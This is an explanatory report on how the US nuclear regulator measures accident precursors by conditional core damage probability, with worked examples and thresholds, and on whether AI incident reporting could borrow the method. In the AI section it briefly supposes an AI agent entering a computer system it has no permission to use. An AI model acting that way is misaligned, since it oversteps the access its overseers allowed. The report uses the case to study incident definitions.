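# Defining accident precursors by conditional probability, in nuclear power and in AI

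## Accident precursors and how the nuclear regulator came to measure them

An accident precursor is an event or condition that forms part of a possible path to a severe accident that did not happen. A safety pump that fails its monthly test can be one, and so can a power cut that a plant survives on its emergency generators. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, has studied such events since 1979 through its Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) program. For each event, analysts calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage, meaning overheating that damages the fuel. The event counts as a precursor if that probability reaches a set value, usually one in a million. People who write reporting rules for artificial intelligence also want to learn from dangerous events that ended harmlessly. Whether they can borrow the nuclear method is an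 open question, because it depends on a detailed model of how a reactor fails.

Other industries use the term more loosely. For the National Academy of Engineering's *The Accident Precursors Project* (2004), a committee of people from aviation, aerospace, chemicals, health care and nuclear power deliberately counted as precursors all "conditions, events, and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents". The committee defined a near miss as a fragment of an accident scenario that occurs without the accident. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes near accidents as events that did no harm but could have under slightly different circumstances. She traces the interest in them to an assumption among engineers, which she dates to 1931, that only chance separates a near accident from an accident. The ASP program attempts to quantify that chance.

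### Event trees, fault trees and conditional probability

The calculation uses probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a method of estimating how often a complex system will fail by breaking it into parts and working out which combinations of failures would cause the whole system to fail. The analyst first picks an end state, the outcome whose probability is to be estimated, which for the ASP program is core damage. The analyst then lists initiating events, which are disturbances that require the safety systems to respond, such as a sudden reactor shutdown or the loss of outside electricity. Barriers such as pumps, valves, backup generators, and trained operators can keep an initiating event from leading to the end state.

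In a small example with invented figures, a plant loses its main feedwater, the flow of water that carries heat away from the reactor. Two barriers remain. An auxiliary feedwater system should start automatically, and if it does not, the operators can still cool the core by pumping water in at high pressure and letting steam out. An event tree is a diagram that starts from the loss of feedwater and branches at each barrier into success and failure. Only one path ends in core damage, the one where both barriers fail.

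The analyst draws a fault tree to estimate the probability at the first fork. The tree starts with a failure ("auxiliary feedwater delivers no water"), works back to the faults that could cause it, and joins them with "and" and "or". Suppose the system has two pumps, either of which is enough, and both draw water through one strainer. The system fails if pump A *and* pump B fail, *or* if the strainer clogs. If each pump fails independently once in 100 attempts, both fail together once in 10,000. If the strainer also clogs once in 10,000, the system fails about twice in 10,000. If the operators then have a one-in-ten chance of failing, the probability of core damage after a loss of feedwater is about 2 in 100,000.

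In November 1975, resin beads leaked into the water supply at the Kewaunee plant and clogged the strainers on all three auxiliary pumps. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists the event with a core damage probability of 3 in 100. Engineers call such an event a common-cause failure, because a single cause disabled multiple pieces of backup equipment.

The figure of 2 in 100,000 is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing given that another has happened. It changes with what else is known. If feedwater stops on a day when pump A is disassembled for maintenance, pump A is certain to fail, and auxiliary feedwater fails whenever pump B does, about once in 100 attempts. The probability of core damage therefore rises to about 1 in 1,000. Nobody is hurt in either case, and the reactor may behave identically, but less protection is left when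 pump A is unavailable. Minarick, Harris and colleagues (1988), in the 1986 volume of *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, explain the number as a measure of the "residual protection" available during the event.

The NRC calls the result a conditional core damage probability when an initiating event occurred. Often there was no initiating event, but the plant ran for a time with safety equipment missing or impaired. For this kind of event, called a degraded condition, analysts calculate how much the probability of core damage rose while the condition lasted.

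### From the Reactor Safety Study to Three Mile Island

This was not possible for reactors until 1975, when the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400) supplied the first probabilistic risk assessment of commercial nuclear power. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison 2004), a history of the Accident Sequence Precursor program by one of the engineers who worked on its models, begins with that study. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then set up an independent group to review the study, usually known as the Lewis Committee. In its 1978 report, the committee asked the NRC to make more use of operating data and to subject potentially significant accident sequences and precursors, as they occurred, to "the kind of analysis contained in WASH-1400". Part of the reason was that a risk model contains only the sequences its makers thought of. The committee accepted that unidentified sequences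 might add a small increment to the total risk, and events at working plants could reveal some of them.

One such event had already taken place on 24 September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A false signal closed a feedwater valve, and the water level in one steam generator fell. A relief valve on the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under pressure, opened and shut nine times in quick succession and then stuck open. Cooling water escaped and the pressure dropped, but the water level in the pressurizer rose. The operators apparently took the rising level to mean that the reactor had enough water, and they interfered with the emergency pumps that were adding more. About 20 minutes after the valve stuck, they closed a second valve in the same line, which stopped the loss of water. The reactor had been running at 9 percent power, and the event had no serious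 consequences.

Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident began at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 with a malfunction that Kemeny (1979), in *An extremely small malfunction ... and then something terrible happened*, described as unimportant in itself. Kemeny chaired the commission that President Carter appointed two weeks after the accident. The plant lost feedwater, and the relief valve opened and failed to close. The operators again misread the situation, and this time the core was severely damaged.

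Accounts differ on who knew about the event at Davis-Besse. The National Academy of Engineering committee, relying on a later book, wrote that the plant's management had learned from it but had told no one outside. The President's Commission found that both the NRC and Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the reactors at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, had investigated the event, but neither had told the utilities how operators should respond. More than a year before Three Mile Island, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer had written in an internal memorandum that if the same thing had happened at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered. The Commission's account deserves more weight because the Commission investigated the matter itself. By that account, the information had left the plant, but the people who held it had no routine for deciding how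 serious it was or who needed to know.

The stuck valve at Davis-Besse was a missed precursor. The ASP program's analysts later put the probability of core damage that day at 1 in 1,000, the level at which the NRC now calls a precursor significant. They put it at 3 in 100 for an event in December 1977, when operators at Davis-Besse found both emergency feedwater pumps inoperable, and at 3 in 10 for an instrument failure at the Rancho Seco plant in California in March 1978. The stuck valve therefore ranks low among the significant events, and the number alone would not necessarily have prevented Three Mile Island. A calculation would have brought the event to the regulator's attention, but someone would still have had to read it closely, as the engineer had, to see that other crews would probably make the same mistake.

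Oak Ridge National Laboratory began work on the program on 15 June 1979, eleven weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island. A special inquiry into the accident called for systematic evaluation of operating experience across the industry, and the NRC today also credits that inquiry. But the inquiry reported in January 1980, half a year after the Oak Ridge work began, so the idea came from the Lewis Committee.

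### The 1982 report and its verbal definition

The Oak Ridge team had unusually good data. American reactor operators must report to the NRC any event in which a plant departs from the basis of its license or a safety function fails or degrades. The NRC keeps resident inspectors at every plant and can impose severe penalties, and Sattison considers compliance "virtually absolute". These licensee event reports became compulsory only in mid-1975, but the team also used comparable reports from earlier years.

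*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), published in June 1982, gave the first full results, covering 1969 to 1979. It defined precursors as "important elements in a chain of events" that could lead to core damage. It counted an event as a precursor if at least one function needed to deal with an initiating event had failed, if more than one such function had degraded, or if an unusual initiating event had occurred, such as a total loss of outside power or a stuck-open relief valve.

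The team screened about 19,400 reports, reviewed 529 in detail and kept 169 as precursors. For each precursor, the analysts drew two event trees. One showed what had happened and how it might have gone on to damage the core. The other showed a hypothetical accident in which the same equipment failures would have mattered. The models were crude. According to Sattison, each of the two American reactor designs had one standard set of trees, covering four initiating events: loss of main feedwater, loss of outside power, a small leak of reactor coolant, and a break in a steam line. Events that fitted none of these needed their own trees. The analysts also allowed for the chance that operators would fix a failure in time.

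Minarick and Kukielka used probability only after the events had been selected. They calculated the chance of severe core damage for each of the 169 events, ranked the events by it, and labeled the 52 with a chance of at least one in a thousand "significant". An event with a tiny probability still counted as a precursor if it had passed one of the verbal tests. In his preface, William Cottrell, who directed the Oak Ridge center, called the selection subjective and said he did not expect every specialist to agree with it. He also pointed out that the same criteria would have served if the outcome had been failure of the fuel's cladding or a complete meltdown. The choice of outcome therefore hardly affected which events were selected, though the probabilities depended on it entirely.

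The calculations drew most of the criticism. According to a later NRC account, the published report was still controversial after two rounds of drafts because it implied a comparatively high rate of severe accidents, between 1.7 and 4.5 per thousand years of reactor operation. When the agency sent a summary to one of its licensing appeal boards in July 1982, Novak added in *Board Notification (BN-82-75)* that the document did not represent an NRC position on the probability of accidents.

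### The first numerical cut-off

For several years the program kept its verbal definition of a precursor while its models improved. The analysts found 58 precursors among the events of 1980 and 1981. Starting with the 1984 events, they grouped plants that respond similarly to trouble into classes and gave each class its own event trees. Sattison sees this as a change of purpose, from estimating the industry's average risk towards judging particular events.

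Better models exposed how much the words let through. The analysts identified 145 precursors for 1984, 1985 and 1986 together, and the distribution that Sattison reproduces is very wide:

| Conditional core damage probability | Precursors, 1984–1986 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or more | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | 32 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | 59 |
| 1 in a billion to 1 in a million | 47 |
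| Below 1 in a billion | 6 |

More than a third of the events on the list had a conditional probability below one in a million. The highest and lowest probabilities differ by a factor of more than ten million, yet every event met the same description. In the report on 1986, the last to use purely verbal criteria, Minarick and colleagues were already making exceptions. Losses of feedwater happened so often that the team counted one as a precursor only if something else had failed too. This exception had roughly the same effect as a numerical threshold.

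According to Sattison, the analysis of the 1987 events was the first in which the program used a quantitative criterion to decide what was a precursor. The analysts found 63 precursors and put only the 33 with a probability above one in a million in the main body of the report. This threshold soon became a rule. The program had skipped 1982 and 1983 to catch up with current events, and it returned to them in the 1990s. Forester's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents* describes 109 precursors from those two years, all with a probability of one in a million or more.

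Reviewers still screen incoming reports against written criteria before anyone calculates a probability, and the NRC says about 85 percent of reports drop out at this stage. One criterion admits any event that, in the reviewers' experience, could have led to core damage. The program also could not measure every event that looked potentially significant. For 1990, it listed 28 precursors and another 53 such events that the analysts found impractical to analyze or knew too little about. By then the work had been going on for more than a decade, and the analysts had the designs of the reactors they were studying.

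### "Plausibly" and the missing risk model for AI

Definitions for AI are currently closer to the nuclear practice of 1982. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose definitions many governments draw on, proposed a set of terms in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024). An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm: injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident", and a serious AI hazard is one that could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. Other definitions exist, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that no consensus definition of an AI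 incident had emerged by July of that year. Its own working definition also includes near misses, which are events that could have resulted in harm but did not.

The OECD uses "plausibly" much as Minarick and Kukielka used "possibly" when they wrote of events "possibly leading to core damage", but they could test the word against a short list of safety functions and initiating events. The OECD attaches no probability to its word. Suppose an AI agent gains access to a computer system it has no permission to use, and does nothing there. One reviewer may find a path from that event to a disaster plausible, another may find it far-fetched, and they cannot use the definition to settle the disagreement.

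A numerical threshold could settle what counts as an AI precursor only if there were a way to calculate the probability. Someone would have to choose an end state, trace the paths to it from the kinds of events people observe, identify the barriers along each path, and estimate how often each barrier fails. The National Academy of Engineering committee warned that a precise definition of reportable precursors may be impossible for new or immature technologies, and for systems that have no quantitative risk analysis. AI can therefore have a definition like the NRC's only if an existing risk model connects AI events to catastrophe well enough to support one. If none does, a regulator would need an alternative.

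## Calculating how close a reactor event came to core damage

### From the plant's report to a candidate event

The ASP program works mainly from licensee event reports. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, under contract to the NRC, read each report from a power reactor unless it concerns security. They check it against the program's written criteria, which the NRC first drew up in 1988, and forward any event that meets at least one. An unplanned shutdown qualifies if something else also went wrong, such as two control rods failing to enter the core. A shutdown that began with a loss of outside power or a leak of reactor coolant also qualifies, as does the loss of a safety function in a single train, one of several parallel sets of equipment that can each do the same job. An event also qualifies if plant engineers estimate its core damage probability at one in a million or more.

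*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) counts 165 reports for 2024. Screeners dropped 141 of them and sent the other 24 to NRC analysts.

Analysts can often dismiss an event without a full calculation by assuming the worst about how long the equipment was out and what it could no longer do. If the result is still below the threshold, the event is not a precursor. An event also does not count if the equipment was impaired but would have worked. At Dresden 2 in Illinois, workers found air in the pipes of an emergency cooling system, but a contractor studied the system and concluded that it would have worked. At Hatch 2 in Georgia, a false signal shut off the same kind of system for about four hours. The plant's license allows such a system to be out for 14 days, so the analysts dropped the event without calculating anything.

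This review or further analysis ruled out 16 of the 24 reports. The other eight yielded nine precursors, because one report from Susquehanna in Pennsylvania covered two reactors. No report covered the tenth precursor of 2024. A diesel generator at Waterford in Louisiana failed during a 24-hour test in October, and the program learned of it through an NRC inspection finding.

Waterford's missing report points to a gap in the rules. The NRC acknowledges that plants do not usually file a report when one train fails in a system that has several, so its analysts also read inspection reports and talk to regional staff. A generator failure at Sequoyah in Tennessee in September 2023, about four and a half hours into a 24-hour run, also came to light without a report. Inspectors at first treated the failure as the plant's fault but later decided that they could not attribute it to any violation. The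 NRC's enforcement staff assess only errors by the plant, so they produced no final figure. The ASP analysts, who can count an event as a precursor even without a violation, made their own calculation. *Failure of Emergency Diesel Generator '1B' During Testing* (Hunter, 2025) puts the added probability of core damage at 10 in a million for one reactor and 5 in a million for the other.

More often, the program takes its result from an NRC enforcement assessment. Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 came from inspection findings, which the NRC grades by color. White means that the plant's error raised the probability of core damage by 1 to 10 in a million, and the program records the color as its result. Analysts do not use the enforcement grade when unrelated faults overlapped, because an enforcement assessment normally covers one error at a time.

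### The plant's own risk model

A detailed analysis needs a model of the particular plant. The NRC keeps its own models, called standardized plant analysis risk (SPAR) models. Each one combines the plant's layout of safety systems with failure rates from the whole industry. Plant owners also have models, which are generally somewhat more detailed. *Risk Assessment in Event Evaluation* (Smith, Kelly and colleagues, 2016), a course for NRC analysts, uses a generic SPAR model with 29 event trees, 250 fault trees and 3,689 basic events. Basic events are the smallest failures in the model, such as one pump failing to start. Together, the trees and events produce 2,144 accident sequences.

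The analyst's main task, which Smith and colleagues call mapping, is to change the model until it represents the plant as it was during the event. This requires a chronology, the cause of each failure, a record of what the operators did, and a list of equipment that was out of service for testing. The analyst compares the event with the model and adds whatever the model is missing. For the first calculation, the analyst assumes the crew fixes nothing. The analyst then considers which failures the crew could have fixed in time, checks the paths that contribute most to the probability of core damage, and often revises the model again.

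Software reduces the trees to a list of minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that lead to core damage. In a teaching example from Smith and colleagues, an initiating event leads to core damage if any two of components A, B and C fail, or if D fails alone. The failure probabilities of A, B, C and D are 0.1, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.005 respectively. After the initiating event, the probability of core damage is about 0.04. If C is already broken, the failure of A, B or D alone leads to core damage, and the probability rises to 0.28. Adding the probabilities of A, B and D gives 0.305, which is slightly too high because it counts some cases more than once. The difference matters less in most reactor calculations, where the probabilities are much smaller.

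### The two formulas

For an initiating event, analysts calculate the conditional core damage probability:

CCDP = P(core damage | the observed initiating event and the observed failures)

The vertical bar means "given". Analysts assign a probability of 1 to the initiating event that occurred and 0 to every other initiating event. They do not use the event to revise their estimate of how often such events happen.

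For a degraded condition, they calculate the increase in core damage probability over the exposure time T, which is how long the condition lasted:

ΔCDP = P(core damage during T | degraded plant) − P(core damage during T | normal plant)

Analysts subtract the normal probability of core damage from the probability with the fault, because a reactor without the fault also runs some risk over any 30 or 90 days. When both probabilities are small, the difference is close to the rise in the yearly frequency of core damage multiplied by T in years. Smith and colleagues point out that analysts have sometimes mislabeled this difference as a conditional core damage probability.

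Analysts must calculate a conditional core damage probability (CCDP) if the reactor shut down, and can calculate only an increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) if it did not. When a reactor shuts down while equipment is already degraded, they calculate both and keep the higher figure to avoid counting the same fault twice.

### An invented example

Suppose a plant loses all outside power. Two diesel generators should start, and either one is enough. If both fail, the crew has a limited time to restore power, during which a steam-driven pump that needs no electricity can cool the core. In this invented plant, core damage follows only if both generators fail (probability 0.002), power does not return in time (0.1) and the pump fails (0.05). The CCDP is the product of these three probabilities, or 1 in 100,000.

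| Invented case | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No outside power; both generators work | 0.002 × 0.1 × 0.05 | CCDP of 1 in 100,000 |
| No outside power; generator A fails | 0.067 × 0.1 × 0.05 | CCDP of 3.3 in 10,000 |
| Normal outside power; generator A out for 90 days | 0.0074 × (0.00033 − 0.00001) | ΔCDP of 2.4 in a million |

In the second case, generator A fails and B starts. The 0.067 is the probability that B fails too, given that A has failed. In the third case, A is broken for 90 days while the plant runs normally. This plant loses outside power 0.03 times a year on average, so the chance of losing it during those 90 days is about 0.0074. Analysts multiply that chance by the difference between the CCDP with A broken and the CCDP with both generators available.

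### Why success does not count as certain

In the first case both generators worked, but the calculation deliberately includes a 0.002 chance that both fail. The NRC's handbook for its analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), calls this convention the "Failure Memory Approach". In the December 2025 revision, as before, analysts enter whatever failed as failed. Equipment that worked, or was not called on, is "assumed capable of failing with nominal probability".

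The conditional core damage probability (CCDP) takes the failures in an event as given but treats most of the successes as uncertain. If analysts treated every success as certain, the CCDP would be zero for every event in which the core survived, because at least one barrier held on every path to core damage. The fact that those barriers held once does not show how likely they were to hold.

The same convention applies to human actions. Suppose a steam-driven pump starts to leak oil and a worker switches it off before it destroys itself. The NRC has analysts include the chance that the worker would have reached the pump room too late. Analysts also account for any difficulty a crew had in fixing something, and they allow for failure even if the crew succeeded.

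If generator A fails and engineers test B the next morning and find it sound, the NRC forbids analysts to lower the figure on the basis of that test. The NRC reasons that a shared fault is unlikely even after one generator has failed, so the test would nearly always find B sound, and giving credit for it would remove a "small, but potentially risk significant, chance" from the calculation. This rule discards real information about whether A's fault had spread, which is a flaw if the question is what state B was in that day. But the rule suits comparisons across plants and years, for which analysts need to know how much protection a plant could count on before anyone knew the outcome.

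To decide what counts as a failure, analysts use the model's standard, which is often looser than the license's. If the license requires a pump to deliver 600 gallons a minute but 500 is enough to cool the core, a pump that delivers 500 has not failed. A generator that takes 20 seconds to pick up its load instead of the required 10 has usually not failed either. For equipment that still works but has become less reliable, analysts raise the failure probability instead of setting it to 1.

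### Common-cause failure

If the two generators in the invented plant failed independently, each with probability 0.03, both would fail with probability 0.0009. The example uses 0.002 because generators that share a design, a maintenance crew and a fuel supplier can fail for the same reason. When A has failed, the probability that B fails too is 0.002 divided by 0.03, or 0.067. That is more than twice B's usual 0.03, because A's failure is evidence that something may be wrong with both.

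The real models apply this reasoning to larger groups. In the NRC's worked example, a plant has three diesel generators, each with a 2.7 percent chance of failing while it runs. Industry records for groups of three show that one generator fails alone in about 98.6 percent of cases, two fail together in 1.1 percent, and all three fail in 0.35 percent. Before any failure, the common-cause part of the probability of losing all three is about 1 in 10,000. Once one generator has failed, it is about 39 in 10,000, or 37 times as high. Most of the increase comes from the 0.35 percent chance that the observed failure is one that disables all three.

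The result also depends on why the generator is unavailable. If it is out for planned maintenance, the corresponding figure is only 2.5 in 10,000, since maintenance gives no reason to suspect the other generators. After a failure, the software adjusts the other generators' failure probabilities only if the analyst marks the failed component as "TRUE". If the analyst instead enters a failure probability of 1, the software leaves the other probabilities unchanged.

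The NRC says its models account for how well people run a plant mainly through common-cause failure and the analysis of human error. A fault tree represents poor maintenance as a higher chance that similar machines fail together, rather than as a separate item. The models usually link only similar components within one system. A bad batch of circuit breakers could disable several systems at once, and analysts have to treat that possibility as an uncertainty outside the standard calculation. For the few components that two reactors on a site can share, NRC staff reviewed 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021 and found that only about a tenth involved more than one reactor. Since 2025, analysts have multiplied the probabilities for such links by 0.1, pending better figures.

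### Exposure time and overlapping outages

Plants test their standby equipment at intervals, typically every month. When a generator fails its test, it may have been broken for a day or for the whole month, and ΔCDP rises in proportion to the time. The NRC has rules for estimating it:

- If the fault arose when the crew last ran the machine, or if nobody can find the cause, the exposure time is the whole interval since the last successful run.
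- If something like corrosion could have disabled the machine at any point in the interval, analysts use half of it.
- If the machine wears out only while it runs, they count back through its tests to the point where it could no longer have run for 24 hours, the time that the models normally require. A generator that runs for four hours a month and fails at the end of September has an exposure time of six months.

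Analysts also count the time for repair, which ends when the machine passes a new test. They normally cap the total at one year, so a design flaw that dates from the plant's construction scores no higher than the same flaw would after a year. The analyst describes the longer history in the text.

Two outages can be much worse if they overlap. Suppose that in the invented plant, generator B is out for maintenance during 5 of the 90 days when A is broken. On those days the plant has no working generator, and a loss of outside power would lead to core damage with a probability of 0.1 × 0.05, or 1 in 200. The five days contribute about 2.1 in a million, nearly as much as all 90 days with only A out. The total rises from 2.4 to about 4.3 in a million.

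Analysts find such overlaps by reading the plant's other event reports, going back at most a year. They then split the period into segments and calculate each one separately. In an NRC example, two pumps in different systems are each out for three months, and the outages overlap for six weeks. The analyst treats those six weeks as one condition and each pump's remaining outage time as a separate condition. The models already include an average amount of maintenance, so the analyst must also avoid counting a planned outage twice. Analysts miss some overlaps because a report can reveal an outage after the analysis is complete, and the NRC does not redo finished analyses.

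### Recovery by the operators

The 0.1 in the invented example is the probability that nobody restores power in time. The NRC distinguishes recovery, such as opening a valve by hand when its motor fails, from repair, which means fixing the motor. Analysts may give credit for either only if the crew could do it before the core overheats. The crew must have enough people, some sign that something is wrong, and normally a written procedure or training. Most models leave out repairs because core damage would usually come first. Outside power and diesel generators are exceptions, since the industry has records of how long it takes to restore them.

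Analysts are wary of crediting more than one repair attempt. If two generators fail, they assume the crew works on the one that is easier to fix and credit only that attempt. When they credit attempts in different systems, they assume less time and fewer people for the later one.

An event stays on the list of precursors even if operators recover from it. In February 1996, Catawba 2 in South Carolina lost outside power during a storm, and a breaker that should have connected an emergency generator to its safety equipment failed to close. Operators closed it after 2 hours and 25 minutes. The NRC gives the event a conditional core damage probability (CCDP) of 2 in 1,000, which makes it a significant precursor.

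### Sensitivity tests and review

A result near the threshold can depend on a few judgments. If the analyst treated the invented plant's two generators as fully independent, the ΔCDP for the 90-day outage would fall from 2.4 to about 1.1 in a million. If the fault could also have arisen at any time in the 90 days, halving the exposure time would lower the result to about 0.5 in a million. The event would then no longer be a precursor, though only the assumptions had changed. NRC analysts have to identify the assumptions that most affect the result and, where possible, recalculate with different ones.

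A second analyst and the branch chief then review every evaluation, including those that find no precursor. If the result exceeds the threshold, the division's management also reviews it, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment on the assumptions and the result. The operator knows the equipment best but also has an interest in a low figure. The NRC publishes its detailed analyses, including those with results below the threshold, so outsiders can see which assumptions the analysts chose.

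Hunter did not complete the Sequoyah analysis until 16 months after the generator failed. When the NRC has to decide within days whether to send a special inspection team, it uses the same models to make a quicker estimate.

### The loss of power at South Texas 1

Unit 1 of the South Texas Project, a plant with two reactors, lost outside power on 24 July 2024 and shut down automatically from full power. According to the NRC's *Event Notification Report for July 24, 2024* (2024), the plant declared an "unusual event" at 7:18 a.m. because Unit 1 had been without any outside power for more than 15 minutes. Unit 1's emergency generators and auxiliary feedwater pumps started, and Unit 2 kept running. In September the NRC (2024) announced a special inspection. It attributed the shutdown to a fire in the switchyard, where the lines from the grid come in, and said that safety equipment had behaved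 unexpectedly but that the public had been in no danger.

Hunter gives the event a conditional core damage probability (CCDP) of 4 in a million. The analysts could calculate this before the cause of the fire was settled, because they set the probability of the initiating event to 1 regardless of its cause. The inquiry into the cause took much longer. The NRC's notice of violation, *South Texas Project Electric Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026), followed an inspection, completed in March 2026, that reviewed an outside evaluation of the probable causes.

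The event counts as a precursor, but an apparently riskier fire from the same year does not, so anyone who judged the two fires by the list of precursors alone would rank them in the wrong order. In March 2024 a transformer fire at Waterford shut down the reactor and cut outside power to part of its safety equipment. Hunter puts the CCDP at 6 in a million. For initiating events, the program raises the threshold at some plants to the CCDP of a lasting loss of feedwater or of the condenser, which normally carries away the reactor's heat. At Waterford that threshold is 18 in a million, so the fire falls below it.

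South Texas had two more precursors in 2024. In May, Unit 2 shut down automatically after a transformer that supplied outside power stopped unexpectedly. In October, a relief valve at Unit 1 failed to open from the control room. *Condition Prohibited by Technical Specifications and Potential Loss of Safety Function* (Hunter, 2025) confirmed a ΔCDP of 3 in a million for the valve failure. Before 2024, the site had only one precursor on record, from 1993.

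### Ten years of precursors

Six of the country's ten precursors in 2024 involved diesel generators or their ventilation, with exposure times of 93 to 274 days. Failures like the one in the invented example are thus typical of the program's work. Hunter counts 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the program began, and finds no significant trend in their overall rate. But generator failures have become more common, with 16 precursors in three years, which ties the program's record set from 1990 to 1992.

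The number of precursors is a poor measure of the total risk. Two of the 74 events, both losses of outside power, had a probability of at least 1 in 10,000. Together they account for about 65 percent of the risk from all the decade's precursors. A year with one such event can carry more risk than several years with ten minor ones, so the program also publishes an index that adds up the probabilities.

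The NRC published its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) on 16 June 2026. In a Federal Register notice (2026) the same day, it stated that no event at a commercial nuclear plant had met its criteria for an "abnormal occurrence" in fiscal year 2025. Those criteria cover significant precursors, so the agency reported no event for that year with a probability of core damage of 1 in 1,000 or more.

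## Choosing the probability at which an event counts

The NRC uses different thresholds for degraded conditions, such as equipment faults, and initiating events, such as a reactor trip (a sudden shutdown). A degraded condition is a precursor if the increase it caused in the probability of core damage (the ΔCDP) was at least one in a million. The threshold for an initiating event is a conditional core damage probability (CCDP) of one in a million or the plant's own CCDP for an unrecoverable loss of feedwater or the condenser, whichever is higher.

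The NRC has worded the plant-specific part of the threshold in two ways. In its 2024 program description, it takes the CCDP for each of the two losses and uses the larger. Its public page, *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, updated in July 2025, refers to a loss of feedwater "and" condenser heat sink, which could mean a single event in which both fail. This reading could produce a higher threshold, because a plant that loses both has less protection left than one that loses only one. The 2024 wording is more explicit and probably the better guide.

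### Why ordinary shutdowns do not count

Since 1988 the higher threshold for initiating events has excluded uncomplicated trips, in which the plant loses no safety equipment. The plant-specific threshold serves the same purpose as the verbal exception of 1986. A flat threshold of one in a million would include some of these trips. The NRC's *Technical Basis for the At-Power Significance Determination Process* (2020), a manual for grading inspection findings, states that at many plants even an uncomplicated loss of feedwater adds more than one in a million per year to the core damage frequency. With a flat threshold, such a plant could have a precursor every time it lost feedwater, even if every safety system worked.

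The NRC's *Results, Trends, and Insights of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, which covers fiscal years 2012 and 2013, reports that essentially all losses of outside power exceed the probability threshold for a precursor. These losses made up 60 percent of the 60 precursors from 2003 to 2012 that began with an initiating event.

The transformer fire that tripped Waterford's reactor in March 2024 fell below the threshold even though it involved several problems. The fire badly damaged a second transformer that should have taken over the supply to one train of safety equipment, so a diesel generator had to power that train. The fire brigade took 41 minutes to put the fire out. After the trip, the valves that control feedwater switched to manual and let in too much water, which cooled the reactor system. Its pressure fell far enough to trigger the signal for emergency injection, but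 recovered before the pumps delivered any water.

The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives the event at Waterford a conditional core damage probability of 6 in a million. The event did not count as a precursor because the plant's threshold for that type of event is 18 in a million. The threshold for a degraded condition at the same plant is 1 in a million, and a diesel generator that failed a test there in October did count, although the reactor never tripped.

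Under the plant-specific rule, the more vulnerable a plant is to a loss of feedwater, the worse an event there has to be before it counts. Two plants can have events with the same CCDP, but only the one at the better-protected plant will count as a precursor. The rule makes sense if the aim is to find events that are unusual for a given plant, but it makes the number of precursors a poor way to compare plants. The NRC does publish the Waterford figure, in an appendix outside the list of precursors.

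### The higher levels and what they trigger

Above the threshold, the NRC uses two further labels, "important" and "significant". The inspection colors have their boundaries at the same probabilities.

| CCDP or ΔCDP | Label in the ASP program | Inspection color |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Not a precursor | Green (very low significance) |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | Precursor | White (low to moderate) |
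| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Precursor | Yellow (substantial) |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Important precursor | Red (high) |
| 1 in 1,000 or more | Significant precursor | Red (high) |

The NRC justifies the "important" level on the grounds that an event with a conditional probability of 1 in 10,000 generally carries more risk than most plants' models estimate for a whole year. In 2013, the plant's operator also got a formal 60 days to review the analysis if an event reached this level. The vocabulary can mislead, because a separate NRC program at that time tracked "significant events", which included precursors with probabilities as low as 1 in 100,000.

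A significant precursor goes into two annual reports to Congress. One covers the agency's performance, for which the NRC's target is zero significant precursors a year. The other lists abnormal occurrences, which a 1974 law defines as events that the NRC considers significant for public health or safety. The latest edition is the NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The draft that Commissioner Wright approved in a *Notation Vote Response Sheet* reproduces the current criteria, in force since August 2025. One criterion covers any reactor event with a CCDP or ΔCDP of 1 in 1,000 or more. Another covers any red finding, and red starts at 1 in 10,000. An operator's error can therefore be reported to Congress at a tenth of the probability that applies when nobody was at fault, unless that event meets some other criterion, such as exceeding a safety limit in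 the license.

The color matters more for the plant itself. The NRC places each reactor in one of five performance categories. A reactor with one or two unresolved items of low safety significance falls into the second, which means extra inspection and follow-up of repairs. For 2025 the NRC put five reactors in that category and none in the higher ones, the last of which requires a shutdown. One of the five was Hope Creek in New Jersey. According to the American Nuclear Society's *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors*, its operator had failed to deal properly with water getting into a diesel generator's lubricating oil.

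The two scales share boundaries but aren't interchangeable, because a color rates the operator's error and a CCDP rates the whole event. The 2010 fire at the Robinson plant in South Carolina had a CCDP of 4 in 10,000, which is in the red range, but inspectors issued two white findings. After an earthquake cut outside power to North Anna in Virginia in 2011, analysts calculated a CCDP of 3 in 10,000 for Unit 1, and the inspection finding was again white. At Wolf Creek in Kansas in 2012, ASP analysts calculated 5 in 10,000 for the loss of outside power itself, while inspectors issued a yellow finding for the condition of a failed transformer. Anyone who borrows the color scale has to decide whether it will rate the operator's error or the danger of the whole event. The NRC has also revised how it defines white and yellow findings when it places plants in categories, to match a change in its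 enforcement policy.

### Real events on the scale

The word "precursor" covers an enormous range, as a few events show when all of them are expressed as chances in a million.

| Event | Chances of core damage in a million | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry 1, 1975: cable fire | 400,000 | Significant |
| Davis-Besse, 1985: loss of main and emergency feedwater | 10,000 | Significant |
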